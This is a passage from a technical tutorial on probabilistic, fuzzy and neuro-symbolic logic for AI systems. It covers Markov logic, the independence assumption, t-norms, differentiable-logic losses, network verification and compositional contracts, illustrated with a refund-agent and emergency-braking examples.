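| Rules in the list | P(A) | P(if A then B) | P(B) |
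|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| If A then B | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both, and "if not B then not A" | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Repeating an exact premise doesn't change what follows from it, but in Markov logic a rule stated twice counts twice. If a shop's instructions stated one rule in two places, the shop would have to remove the duplicate or divide the weight between the two copies. Rückschloß and Weitkämper write that finite weights "lack an intuitive interpretation".

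Engineers who want a fact to have probability p often give it the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). *CLARK* (Khan, Gherardini and colleagues, 2026) uses this conversion in a medical classifier. The conversion is exact if no other rule mentions the fact, but it would fail for the two rules above. Converting their intended probabilities, 0.6 and 0.8, separately gives weights of 0.41 and 1.39. With these weights, "A" has a probability of 0.48 and "if A then B" a probability of 0.90. The weights have to be fitted jointly, either to the intended probabilities or to data. Khan and colleagues fit the weights of their additional rules to patient records and report that this improves classification.

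### Rules that give reasons

Markov logic treats rules as material conditionals, so a fact can be true without any rule to support it. In an example from Rückschloß and Weitkämper, Anna answers the doorbell if Kilian does not, and Kilian answers it if Anna does not. As material conditionals, both rules mean that at least one of them answers. Markov logic therefore allows both to answer, although neither would then have a reason to.

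LPMLN, which combines logic programs with Markov logic, excludes such worlds. Lee and Yang (2017), in *LPMLN, Weak Constraints, and P-log*, define it as follows. We take the rules that a world satisfies and check whether the world is a *stable model* of them, meaning roughly that every fact true in it can be derived from those rules. If it is, it gets the same score as in Markov logic. If not, its probability is zero. With weights of ln 2, the results are:

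| Who answers | Markov logic | LPMLN |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/13 | 1/9 |
| Only Anna | 4/13 | 4/9 |
| Only Kilian | 4/13 | 4/9 |
| Both | 4/13 | 0 |

The world in which nobody answers breaks both rules, so it has a low score, and giving the rules infinite weights would exclude it. Lee and Yang also show that existing solvers for logic programs can find the most probable world by treating the weights as penalties for broken rules. Finding that world is useful for choosing a single explanation, but even the most probable world can have a low probability.

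### Independent facts and shared causes

*Probabilistic logic programming* attaches probabilities to facts instead of weights to rules. The facts are independent, and exact rules derive everything else from them. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, trace this idea to Laplace in 1814. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Computer scientists call this sum a *weighted model count*. Belle (2020), in *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning*, explains that this lets programs reuse methods from SAT solving.

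Independent facts can produce dependent conclusions. Recall the two reviewers who both miss every fraud in a certain language. A program for them needs three independent facts:

- The fraud is in the difficult language, with probability 0.08.
- The first reviewer slips, with probability 0.022.
- The second reviewer slips, with probability 0.022.

Under the rules, a reviewer misses a fraud if the fraud is in the difficult language or the reviewer slips. As before, both reviewers then miss about 8% of frauds. The program produces this dependence only because its author knew about the language and included it. An author who gave each reviewer a separate 10% chance of a miss would find that both miss only 1%.

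### The independence assumption in neuro-symbolic predictors

Neuro-symbolic predictors often use the same calculation, with a neural network supplying the probabilities. The network looks at an input x and gives a separate probability for each *concept*, such as "the light is red". The probability of an answer y is then

P(y | x) = Σ P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x) × … × P(cₙ | x)

where the sum covers the combinations of concepts for which the formula gives y. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the concepts are independent once we know the input. For 20 true-or-false concepts, the network then needs 20 outputs, while an unrestricted distribution has more than a million worlds. The assumption is still standard practice, according to *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026).

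Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, objected that assuming independence makes predictors overconfident. Suppose a network sees a traffic light, and the only rule is that red and green are never on together. If the network gives red and green independent probabilities r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg. Training pushes this towards 1, which it reaches only if r or g is zero. The network must therefore become certain that one particular light is off, even if the image does not show which, and cannot express that the light is either red or green with equal probability.

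The assumption can also make training difficult. Suppose a network must read two digits whose sum is 3. The readings "1 and 2" and "2 and 1" both fit, but a network halfway between them gives each digit an equal chance of being 1 or 2. The sum is then 3 only half the time, so the network cannot move gradually from one solution to the other without getting worse on the way.

Faronius and Dos Martires replied that the overconfidence came from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and included pairs that break the rule. Such a pair can only be two 1s, so the network can learn from it what "on" looks like. The independent predictors showed no bias towards one valid combination, but a single network with one output for each of the four combinations did. The valid output that started with the highest probability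 tended to dominate, and only the random starting weights determined which one that was.

The critics answered in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) that this task happens to reveal what each concept means. In many tasks a network can give correct answers with the wrong concepts, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*. For example, a network might see two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and be told only whether they differ. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, its answers are still correct. All 20 independent predictors learned to answer correctly, but 11 had swapped the digits and were just as confident as the others.

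Nothing in the data shows which reading is right, so a predictor should divide its probability between them. An independent predictor cannot do this while ruling out matching digits. If it gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, each of the four combinations gets 25%, so the digits are as likely to match as to differ. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent predictors can represent this kind of uncertainty only in rare cases, essentially when the formula fixes some concepts completely and leaves the others unconstrained.

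They also tested networks without the assumption. A *joint* network has an output for every combination, and an *autoregressive* one predicts the first digit, then uses that prediction to predict the second. The *even* training method trains a network towards equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the answer. Calibration error is the gap, in percentage points, between a network's confidence in its concept predictions and their accuracy. Every network in the table answered more than 99% of the questions correctly.

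| Network | Training | Concept accuracy, traffic lights | Calibration error, traffic lights | Calibration error, differing digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | usual | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Joint | usual | 69.3% | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| Joint | even | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive | usual | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive | even | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Removing the independence assumption was not enough. The autoregressive network swapped digits as often as the independent one until the training method changed, and the new method made it worse at the traffic-light task. No network did best on both tasks, so a designer has to know whether a task allows shortcuts before choosing a network.

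*Moose* (2026) lists two other remedies that avoid a single independent prediction. BEARS trains several independent predictors to settle on different shortcuts and combines them, so their disagreement reveals the uncertainty. The other, from *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them in steps. Concepts revealed in the same step are independent, but each step depends on what earlier steps revealed. In the digit task, the model could choose the first digit at random and then choose the second to differ from it. The paper reports good calibration and the best accuracy among neuro-symbolic predictors on tasks that include route planning from images.

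*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes independence as a modelling choice, since a program can add shared causes or let concepts depend on one another directly. But van Krieken and colleagues observe that the usual benchmarks come with fixed programs, to which researchers do not add such causes. The objection therefore applies to many predictors in practice, though not to neuro-symbolic methods in general.

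These remedies use maximum entropy as a target. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal predictor as one that spreads its probability evenly over the concepts that the data cannot distinguish. For the swapped digits, this gives each reading 50%. The 50% represents ignorance rather than a rate, because a given network has either swapped the digits or not.

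### When to use a single number

The case for a single number is that many decisions require one. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a year and loses 100 euros on each fraudulent payment. An extra check that stops all such payments would cost 25,000 euros a year. With a range of 0% to 6%, the annual loss is between 0 and 60,000 euros, which does not settle whether to buy the check. With the maximum-entropy estimate of 1.75%, the expected loss is 17,500 euros, so the check is not worth its price. Without an estimate, the shop would still have to decide, and always planning for the worst case can waste money.

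But the shop has observed nothing that favours 17,500 euros over 40,000. The estimate depends on an invented share of fraudulent requests and on the list of terms. As with a fitted copula, measuring the same three exception rates more precisely would not expose the error. The range can be enough for a decision. If the check cost 70,000 euros, even the worst case would not justify it.

A safety claim should be based on the upper end of the range. Suppose the shop promises that the agent pays at most 2% of all requests fraudulently. An agent with exactly the measured exception rates could reach three times that limit, even though the estimate is 1.75%. An estimate is reasonable for budgets and for deciding what to test first, as long as the shop states the assumption behind it and tries other assumptions.

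Stating the assumption can also show what to measure. In the first example, the only assumption behind 0.6 is how often B is true when A is false. If testing shows that B is true in 30% of those cases, the probability of B is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52, and neither a range nor maximum entropy is needed.

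## Vague properties and degrees of truth

Every rate so far has been based on cases in which a statement is clearly true or clearly false. The statement "The reply is polite" also has borderline cases. "Thank you for waiting, and I am sorry that we cannot refund this order" is polite, and "No refund. Stop writing" is not. "Your request does not qualify. See section 4 of the terms" is borderline.

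### Degrees and rates

A politeness degree of 0.5 for the curt reply measures how polite that one reply is, whereas a probability of 0.5 measures how often a kind of reply occurs. Suppose an agent sends entirely polite replies to half of a shop's customers and entirely rude ones to the other half. It sends a polite reply with probability 0.5, but none of its replies is polite to degree 0.5. A second agent sends every customer the same curt reply. The average degree of politeness is 0.5 for both agents, but the shop has to find out what triggers the first agent's rude replies, while it only has to rewrite a sentence for the second.

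The share of people who would call a reply polite is a third number. If 60 of 100 raters call it polite, the share is 0.6, which is a rate over raters and follows the rules of probability.

### Three ways to combine degrees

A t-norm gives the degree of truth of "A and B" from the degree a of A and the degree b of B. The order and grouping of the parts must not matter, raising a degree must never lower the result, and combining a with 1 must give a. The table lists the three best-known t-norms, each with its conditional.

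| t-norm | A and B | If A then B, when b is less than a |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | b |
| Product | ab | b/a |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 1 − a + b |

When b is at least a, all three conditionals have degree 1. In each row, the conditional's degree is the largest that the t-norm can combine with a without the result exceeding b. This makes a graded form of *modus ponens* valid. If A is true to at least degree a, and "if A then B" to at least degree r, then B is true to at least the degree that the t-norm gives for a and r. Suppose a reply is polite to degree 0.8, and "if the reply is polite, it is acceptable" has degree 0.7. The reply is then acceptable to at least degree 0.7 under Gödel, 0.56 under the product and 0.5 under Łukasiewicz.

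Programmers can write whole programs in this way, with a weight on each rule. Moreno, Penabad and Vidal (2016), in *Tuning Fuzzy Logic Programs with Symbolic Execution*, suggest Łukasiewicz for pessimistic scenarios, Gödel for optimistic ones and the product for realistic ones. Their method also lets a programmer leave weights and t-norms open, run the program once, and then choose the ones that best reproduce a set of test cases. One of their programs combines an unknown weight with 0.6, then combines the result with 0.9. If the weight is 0.8, the answer is 0.6 under Gödel, 0.43 under the product and 0.3 under Łukasiewicz, so a user who expects about 0.4 would choose the product. A choice that fits the test cases may still be wrong for other cases.

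### The sorites

In a series of 101 replies, numbered 0 to 100, reply 0 is thoroughly polite, reply 100 is plainly rude, and each reply is only very slightly less polite than the one before. "If reply 0 is polite, reply 1 is polite" seems true, and so does the same conditional for each later pair. But applying modus ponens 100 times then proves that reply 100 is polite. This is the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap because the traditional version removes grains from a heap one at a time. In exact logic, anyone who keeps modus ponens and rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the 100 conditionals, which means accepting that some reply is polite while the next, almost identical one is not.

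With degrees, every conditional can be slightly less than fully true. If each has degree 0.99, the guaranteed degree for "reply 100 is polite" is:

- Gödel: 0.99
- Product: 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366
- Łukasiewicz: 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0

The choice of t-norm determines how small departures from full truth accumulate. Under the Gödel t-norm they do not accumulate, and a chain of inference is as true as its least true step. Under the product t-norm, each step that is true to degree 0.99 removes 1% of the remaining degree of truth. Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, the departures add up in full, as tolerances and exception rates do.

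Łukasiewicz's rule best matches how most people see the case. If politeness falls evenly, by 0.01 per reply, the rule gives each conditional a degree of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so all the premises are nearly true and the conclusion is false. Gödel's rule gives "if reply 50 is polite, reply 51 is polite" a degree of 0.49 and the last conditional a degree of 0. The product rule gives the same two conditionals degrees of 0.49/0.50 = 0.98 and 0/0.01 = 0. Both of these rules avoid the paradox by making at least one plausible-looking step completely false.

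The degree of a phrase such as "most of most" also depends on the rule for combining degrees. If "most" has degree 0.8, then "most of most" has degree 0.8 under Gödel's rule, 0.64 under the product and 0.6 under Łukasiewicz's rule. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) describes a layer added to language models for reasoning with such phrases. The layer uses the product, which treats "most of most" as a fraction of a fraction, but the paper leaves an experimental comparison of the three rules to future work.

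### The same formulas as for probabilities

The three t-norms are also formulas for the probability of "A and B". Gödel's is the upper Boole–Fréchet bound, the product is the value under independence, and Łukasiewicz's is the lower bound. In the example of two reviewers who each miss 10% of frauds, they give 90%, 81% and 80% respectively.

Degrees of truth are still not interchangeable with probabilities, because a t-norm calculates the degree of truth of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone, whereas the separate probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B".

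A single statement is enough to show that every t-norm gives the wrong value for some conjunction. In the next table, A has the value 0.5, so "not A" has the value 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| | A and A | A and not A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 |

No request is both fraudulent and not fraudulent, so the probability of "A and not A" is 0 whatever the probability of A. When A has probability 0.5, the product rule gives 0.25. No other t-norm would give the correct values in both columns, because its inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in each, so its output must be the same. As a degree of truth, 0.25 is easier to defend, because someone might well call the curt reply "polite and not polite" and mean something partly true.

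### Probabilities inside a fuzzy logic

*Two-layer logics* use both probabilities and degrees of truth but keep them distinct. The inner layer contains ordinary true-or-false statements about events. The outer layer contains statements of the form Pr(A), read as "A is probable", whose degree of truth is the probability of A. Since the inner layer follows ordinary logic, the degree of truth of Pr(A and not A) is always 0. Petr Hájek and colleagues introduced the approach in 1995.

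The version that Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026) use in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* combines the outer statements with Łukasiewicz's operations, which amount to arithmetic on probabilities. One of them, ⊕, adds two degrees and stops at 1. The uncertainty-sum rule for the refund agent then becomes a single formula:

Pr(f and p) → Pr(f and not d) ⊕ Pr(d and not e) ⊕ Pr(e and p)

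The formula has degree 1 for every probability distribution, and the stipulated exception rates give the same limit of 6% as before. Deciding whether premises in this logic entail a conclusion is coNP-complete, as it is for ordinary true-or-false statements.

Flaminio and colleagues apply the logic to *abduction*, the search for explanations. An explanation must be consistent with what is already known and must entail the observation when added to it. Researchers usually look for the most likely cause of a single event, but this paper explains how often something happens. In its example, a town's records show that at least 20% of days were both cold and rainy. It is also known that:

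- cold or rainy days are twice as common as days that are sunny and warm
- cold days are 1.5 times as common as warm ones
- rainy days are more common than sunny ones

One explanation is that 40% of days are warm, 30% are sunny, and all the sunny days are warm. Then 60% of days are cold, and 60% are cold or rainy, so practically every rainy day is cold. More than 30% of days are rainy, so more than 30% are cold and rainy. Other percentages would also explain the records, and the method does not establish which explanation is true. Similarly, a shop could look for rates of fraud and missed escalations that would explain a rise in unapproved payments, then check those rates.

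*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) adds operators for what an agent knows and for what holds after an action, whatever its outcome. Both can be used inside the probability operator Pr, as in "the probability that the reviewer knows the request is fraudulent", or outside it, where they give lower and upper probabilities. Suppose the agent escalates a fraud, which may reach a reviewer who catches 80% of frauds or one who catches 90%. The action operator takes the lowest value over the possible outcomes, 0.8, and its counterpart takes the highest, 0.9, so neither requires an estimate of how often each reviewer is on duty.

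The logic can also state a threshold in graded or exact form. If an event has probability 0.6, the graded statement "its probability is at least 0.7" has degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9. A further operator turns every degree below 1 into 0, which gives the exact statement, which is false here. A safety limit needs the exact form, because under the graded form an agent that misses the limit by ten percentage points would look nearly compliant. Deciding whether a formula of this richer language is always true is PSPACE-complete for models in which each state has finitely many successors, although several restricted versions take only polynomial time.

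Both papers are theoretical, and in both the events are exact. "The reply is polite" would have to be restated as something like "the reply is polite to degree 0.8 or more" before Pr could apply to it.

### From a rule to a training loss

Degrees of truth are used differently in training. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a *differentiable logic* as a language for requirements together with a translation of each requirement into a loss function, like those Vehicle generates. Training usually reduces this loss along with the ordinary loss for wrong predictions. It follows the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the loss changes as each quantity changes.

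Take "if f then d", and suppose a network gives one request a fraud score a of 0.9 and a flag score c of 0.3. The material conditional "not f, or d", with the product version of "or", has degree

1 − a + ac = 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37

The loss can be 1 minus this degree, which is 0.63 here. The degree rises at a rate of a = 0.9 as the flag score increases and 1 − c = 0.7 as the fraud score decreases. If we change each score by a tenth of its rate, the flag score rises to 0.39, the fraud score falls to 0.83, and the degree rises to 0.49.

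The shop wants only the first of these changes, but the network can also satisfy the rule by no longer recognising frauds. Training on the rule will push the network towards this unless labelled examples of fraud keep the fraud score from dropping.

However, lowering the condition's degree of truth is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) discusses a network that labels an object as a non-black raven, contrary to the rule "all ravens are black". Most things that are not black are not ravens, so the network is more likely to have mistaken some other object for a raven than to have got the colour wrong. The usual conditionals ignore this imbalance, and the paper proposes a new family of conditionals to deal with it.

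The scores here are a classifier's confidences, which are closer to probabilities than to degrees of politeness, so combining them with a t-norm makes the mistake described above. Some of this error is acceptable in a training loss, which only has to push the network in a useful direction. In the paper's running example, a network gives fairly high confidence to "part of a chair", 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest". The rule is that parts of chairs are cushions or armrests. With product operators, the loss pushes hardest to raise the score for "cushion", which is also the change a person would suggest.

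### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Suppose a requirement has two parts, true to degrees 0.4 and 0.5. Łukasiewicz's "and" gives 0, and still gives 0 if either part improves slightly, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from a requirement it clearly fails. Van Krieken and colleagues show that for n parts with degrees spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gradient is non-zero in only 1/n! of cases, which is half for two parts and about one in 3.6 million for ten.

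A designer can end up with this t-norm without choosing it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) shows that an existing way of encoding rules as matrices amounts to Łukasiewicz's "and".

Gödel's "and" has a gradient only for the part with the lowest degree of truth. When it combines a rule over all requests, training corrects only the request with the lowest degree, which may be a genuine exception. Training can also get stuck. For example, if A, B and C start with degrees of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in "(A or B) and (not A or C)", training raises A until it passes 0.5, then lowers it again. It never changes B or C, although raising either would help. Van Krieken and colleagues found that training reached a full solution from 88.8% of random starting points.

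The product gives some signal unless a degree is exactly zero, but the signal is weak when both degrees are low, which is when it matters most. If both parts have degree 0.1, the gradient for each is only 0.1. Taking the logarithm of the product raises each gradient to 1/0.1 = 10 and turns the loss into the cross-entropy that classifiers already use.

Training with Gödel's conditional can change a score in the wrong direction. Suppose a request has a fraud score of 0.1 and a flag score of 0. The network rates the request as probably honest and leaves it unflagged, as the shop wants. But because the flag score is below the fraud score, "if f then d" has degree 0, and the gradient raises the flag score at full strength and never lowers the fraud score. Training on many such requests would teach the agent to flag honest customers.

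### Comparative experiments

In their own tests, van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvement from mixtures of operators that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. Among the standard t-norms, the product did best in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), while Gödel and Łukasiewicz had vanishing gradients. This problem mostly disappeared when the rule was only an added term in the loss, because the network still learned from its direct predictions. However, when *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) built product operations into the layers of a language model, training became unstable once they made up more than about half of a layer.

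Training settings matter as well as the choice of logical operators. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) report that differentiable logics add a setting that is hard to tune and strongly affects the results.

The most informative comparison checks the trained networks with a verifier. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compare their own logic, QLL, with the fuzzy logics and with DL2 and STL, two logics that other researchers designed for optimisation. QLL gives each statement a score that can be any real number, where lower is truer and zero or less counts as satisfied. For "A and B" it uses a smooth approximation to the larger of the two scores:

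(1/h) ln(e^(ha) + e^(hb))

Here h controls how close the approximation is. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.1 and h is 5, the worse part gets 88% of the gradient and the other gets 12%, so neither is ignored. A satisfied requirement also keeps a gradient.

In one experiment, a network must classify handwritten digits correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.2. The researchers first searched for violations with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. They then ran the verifier Marabou on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The figures are averages over five training runs.

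| Logic in training | Correct on unchanged images | Attack found no violation | Proved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 92.3% | 0% | 0.2% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Marabou found a violation for more than 99% of the images it checked on the networks trained with fuzzy logics, even though these networks look the safest under attack. The likely reason is that a fuzzy loss is flat wherever the rule holds. This spoils the training, and it also spoils the test, because an attack that starts from a correct answer has no slope to follow.

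QLL did clearly better here, but its share of proofs had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. On a simpler requirement without "and" or "or", it tied with STL at 93.4%. In a task with photographs of dice, where the network must never report two opposite faces together, QLL reached 14.7%, compared with 6.2% for networks trained without any rule and between 2.9% and 5.9% for those trained with fuzzy logics. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, and an independent comparison would be useful because they designed QLL themselves.

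### Machine-checked properties

Experiments cannot settle which properties a logic has in general. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, therefore proved such properties in Rocq, an interactive prover. Three of them concern "and":

- It is *idempotent* if "A and A" has the same degree as A.
- It is *associative* if the grouping of the parts makes no difference.
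- It is *shadow-lifting* if improving any one part improves the whole, apart from extreme values.

| t-norm | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |

No logic can have all three properties, as the designers of STL had already proved. If "and" is associative and idempotent, then "A and (A and B)" equals "(A and A) and B", which equals "A and B". So replacing B with "A and B" leaves the whole unchanged. If improving a part always improves the whole, the whole can stay unchanged only if "A and B" has the same degree of truth as B. By the same argument, "A and B" has the same degree as A, so any two statements would have equal degrees.

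A designer therefore has to give up some desirable property. STL lacks associativity, while the product lacks idempotence, which means that a rule stated twice counts twice, as in Markov logic. Affeldt and colleagues consider the product and DL2 the most promising for combining good algebraic properties, usable gradients and a sound proof system.

The work also found mistakes in pen-and-paper proofs. The 2023 framework by Ślusarz and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the new paper, turned comparisons such as "x is at most y" into degrees without a proof that the results stay between 0 and 1, and some of the formulas needed correcting. The original argument that STL is shadow-lifting covered only one of two difficult cases, and the new proof adds the other. These proofs concern the logics and do not show that any network trained with those logics obeys its rules.

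### Why a low loss is not a proof

The loss can be lower on a request where the agent breaks the rule than on one where it obeys. Suppose the agent treats a score above 0.5 as "yes". With a fraud score of 0.6 and a flag score of 0.45, "if f then d" has degree 0.85 under Łukasiewicz, so the loss is only 0.15, but the agent has recognised a fraud and not flagged it. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the loss doubles to 0.3, although the agent obeys the rule.

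Smooth approximations can hide failures too. If both parts of "A or B" fail with a QLL score of 0.1, the smooth version of "or" with h = 5 gives about −0.04, which counts as satisfied. Averaging over many requests hides still more, because an average loss of 0.02 may mean a slight shortfall on every request or complete failure on 2% of them.

Finally, training evaluates the loss only at particular inputs, while the requirement covers every input in a region. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound linking the loss to the requirement. Loss-based methods also do not enforce the requirement once training ends, as *T-ILR* (2025) notes. A team that needs a guarantee has to verify the finished network, for example with Vehicle, or build the requirement into the output layer.

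### The objection to precise degrees

All this assumes that a reply can be polite to degree 0.6 rather than 0.61. Critics object that nothing about the reply, or about how people use the word "polite", could determine such a number. The sorites made it implausible that one small change turns a polite reply into an impolite one. Degrees replace that boundary with others just as sharp, since the series must still have a last reply that is polite to degree 1.

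One answer is that the numbers are a model in which only the order of the degrees, not their exact size, represents something real. Gödel's t-norm suits this answer because it only compares degrees, so it gives equivalent results on any scale that keeps their order. Łukasiewicz's does not, because it adds and subtracts degrees. But of the two, only Łukasiewicz's explains why every step of the sorites seems nearly true, so those who keep only the order lose the best reason for using degrees there.

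Another answer is to use a range, such as 0.5 to 0.7. Ranges are easy to combine, since a t-norm never falls when a degree rises. If two properties each hold to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7, their conjunction has a degree between 0.5 and 0.7 under the Gödel t-norm, 0.25 and 0.49 under the product, and 0 and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz. A range reflects what we know more accurately, although its ends are still exact numbers.

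The degree could also be something measurable, such as the share of raters who call a reply polite. This gives a degree of 0.6 a clear meaning but removes the justification for t-norms, since shares of raters follow the rules of probability.

Some philosophers explain vagueness without degrees of truth. *Supervaluationists* consider every acceptable way of drawing the line and call a statement true if it holds on all of them. "The reply is polite and not polite" is then false even for a borderline reply, as ordinary logic requires. The drawback is that "some reply in the series is polite and the next is not" comes out true, although it is not true of any particular pair. *Epistemicists* hold that there is a sharp line but we cannot know where it is. We could then assign probabilities to its possible positions, and would not need t-norms.

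The dispute matters to a shop only if a decision depends on the exact degree. The shop can often avoid this by replacing "polite" with narrower conditions that a tester can check, such as that every refusal gives a reason and contains no insult. The Singapore and Korean institutes did the same with "sensitive". If the shop keeps "polite" and uses degrees to rank replies or train the agent, it can try all three t-norms and see whether the decision changes.

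## Combining component guarantees into a claim about a whole system

Different teams often build the components of a system, and each team can make promises only about its own component and only under certain conditions. A *contract* expresses such a promise as an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour when A holds. A component meets its contract if the material conditional "if A then G" is true in every case. When A is false, the component can therefore do anything and still meet the contract.

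### Composing two contracts

The three refund premises already have this form. For example, the escalation step assumes a flag and guarantees an escalation. Each guarantee is exactly the next step's assumption, so eliminating d and e leaves "if f then not p".

Usually a guarantee and the next assumption do not match so neatly. Suppose a camera network estimates the distance t to an obstacle and passes its estimate m to a braking controller:

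- The network assumes clear weather and guarantees that m is within 2 metres of t.
- The controller assumes that m is between 0 and 100 metres and guarantees that the car brakes whenever m is at most 22.

We combine the two contracts as follows:

1. Check whether the network's guarantee establishes the controller's assumption. The estimate can be anywhere from t − 2 to t + 2, so it is certain to lie between 0 and 100 only if t is between 2 and 98.
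2. Turn whatever is missing into an assumption about the surroundings. The combined system assumes clear weather and a true distance between 2 and 98 metres.
3. Eliminate m from the guarantees by Fourier–Motzkin elimination. As in the earlier braking example, the car is certain to brake whenever t is at most 20, which is 2 metres below the controller's threshold.

The new contract involves only the weather, the true distance and braking. It gives no guarantee when the obstacle is less than 2 metres away, which is a dangerous gap. At that range the estimate could be negative, and the controller's contract does not cover negative estimates. An engineer can close the gap by replacing negative estimates with zero, which never increases the error because the true distance is never negative.

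Steps 1 and 3 eliminate m in different ways. For the guarantee, we use ordinary elimination, which keeps everything that follows from the two components together. For the assumption, we need a condition that works for every estimate the network might produce, as in weak forgetting. Ordinary elimination would allow any distance up to 102 metres, because at 102 metres the network could produce an estimate of 100, even though it could also produce 104.

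Pacti, a program for working with contracts, automates this calculation by combining the contracts of several components into one that mentions only the inputs and outputs of the whole system. However, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that such tools cannot determine whether a learned component meets its contract in a realistic environment.

### Circular assumptions

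Sometimes two components rely on each other. Suppose the camera's images blur at high speed, so the network guarantees an accurate estimate only if the car travels at 30 m/s or less. The controller guarantees a speed of at most 30 m/s, but only if the estimate is accurate. These two guarantees alone don't prove that the estimate is accurate or that the car stays within 30 m/s, because each assumes the result that the other is meant to establish.

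This conclusion does not follow. If the car travels at 40 m/s and the estimate is badly wrong, both assumptions are false, so both components still meet their contracts.

The circular argument becomes sound if the components take turns and start correctly. Suppose the car starts at rest, and the controller sets each speed using the estimate from the moment before. The first estimate is accurate because the car is not moving. The next speed is therefore at most 30 m/s, which makes the next estimate accurate, and so on. Neither guarantee can ever fail, because everything before the first failure would have been correct, and the component's contract rules out a failure in that case.

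This reasoning works only for guarantees where any breach would occur at a definite moment, so it does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose a payment program is guaranteed to pay eventually once the staff confirm, and the staff are guaranteed to confirm eventually once the program has paid. Both can wait forever without breaking either guarantee.

Exceptions also weaken the argument, because one failure removes the basis for every later step. Suppose each of the two contracts has at most a 0.001% chance of failing at any given moment. Over 1,000 moments there are 2,000 opportunities for failure, so by the uncertainty-sum rule the probability that at least one contract fails is at most 2%. Over 50,000 moments, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

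### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues built, combines different kinds of evidence about contracts. Engineers describe the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language that generates random traffic scenes or other situations. Each piece of evidence gives a lower limit on the probability that a contract holds and a confidence level for that limit:

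- Tests in a simulator give a limit that depends on the number of successes and failures.
- A proof in Lean, an interactive prover, gives a limit of 100% if Lean accepts it.
- An assumption gives whatever limit and confidence the engineer enters, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

ScenicProver combines the limits for two contracts with the lower Boole–Fréchet bound, which allows for any dependence between the components' failures.

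The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that uses the middle of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees the accuracy of the learned camera system. But if the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the middle reading is too, whatever the camera's reading is, because the middle reading is either one of those two or lies between them.

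A proof therefore covers every scene with a wide enough car in dry weather, and the tool tests only the rest. This resembles the earlier combination of a proof for large refunds with tests for small ones. The tool can sort scenes without simulating them because the weather and the car's width are known in advance. A second example is a drone flying along a wall in the wind. Each analysis had eight hours for simulations.

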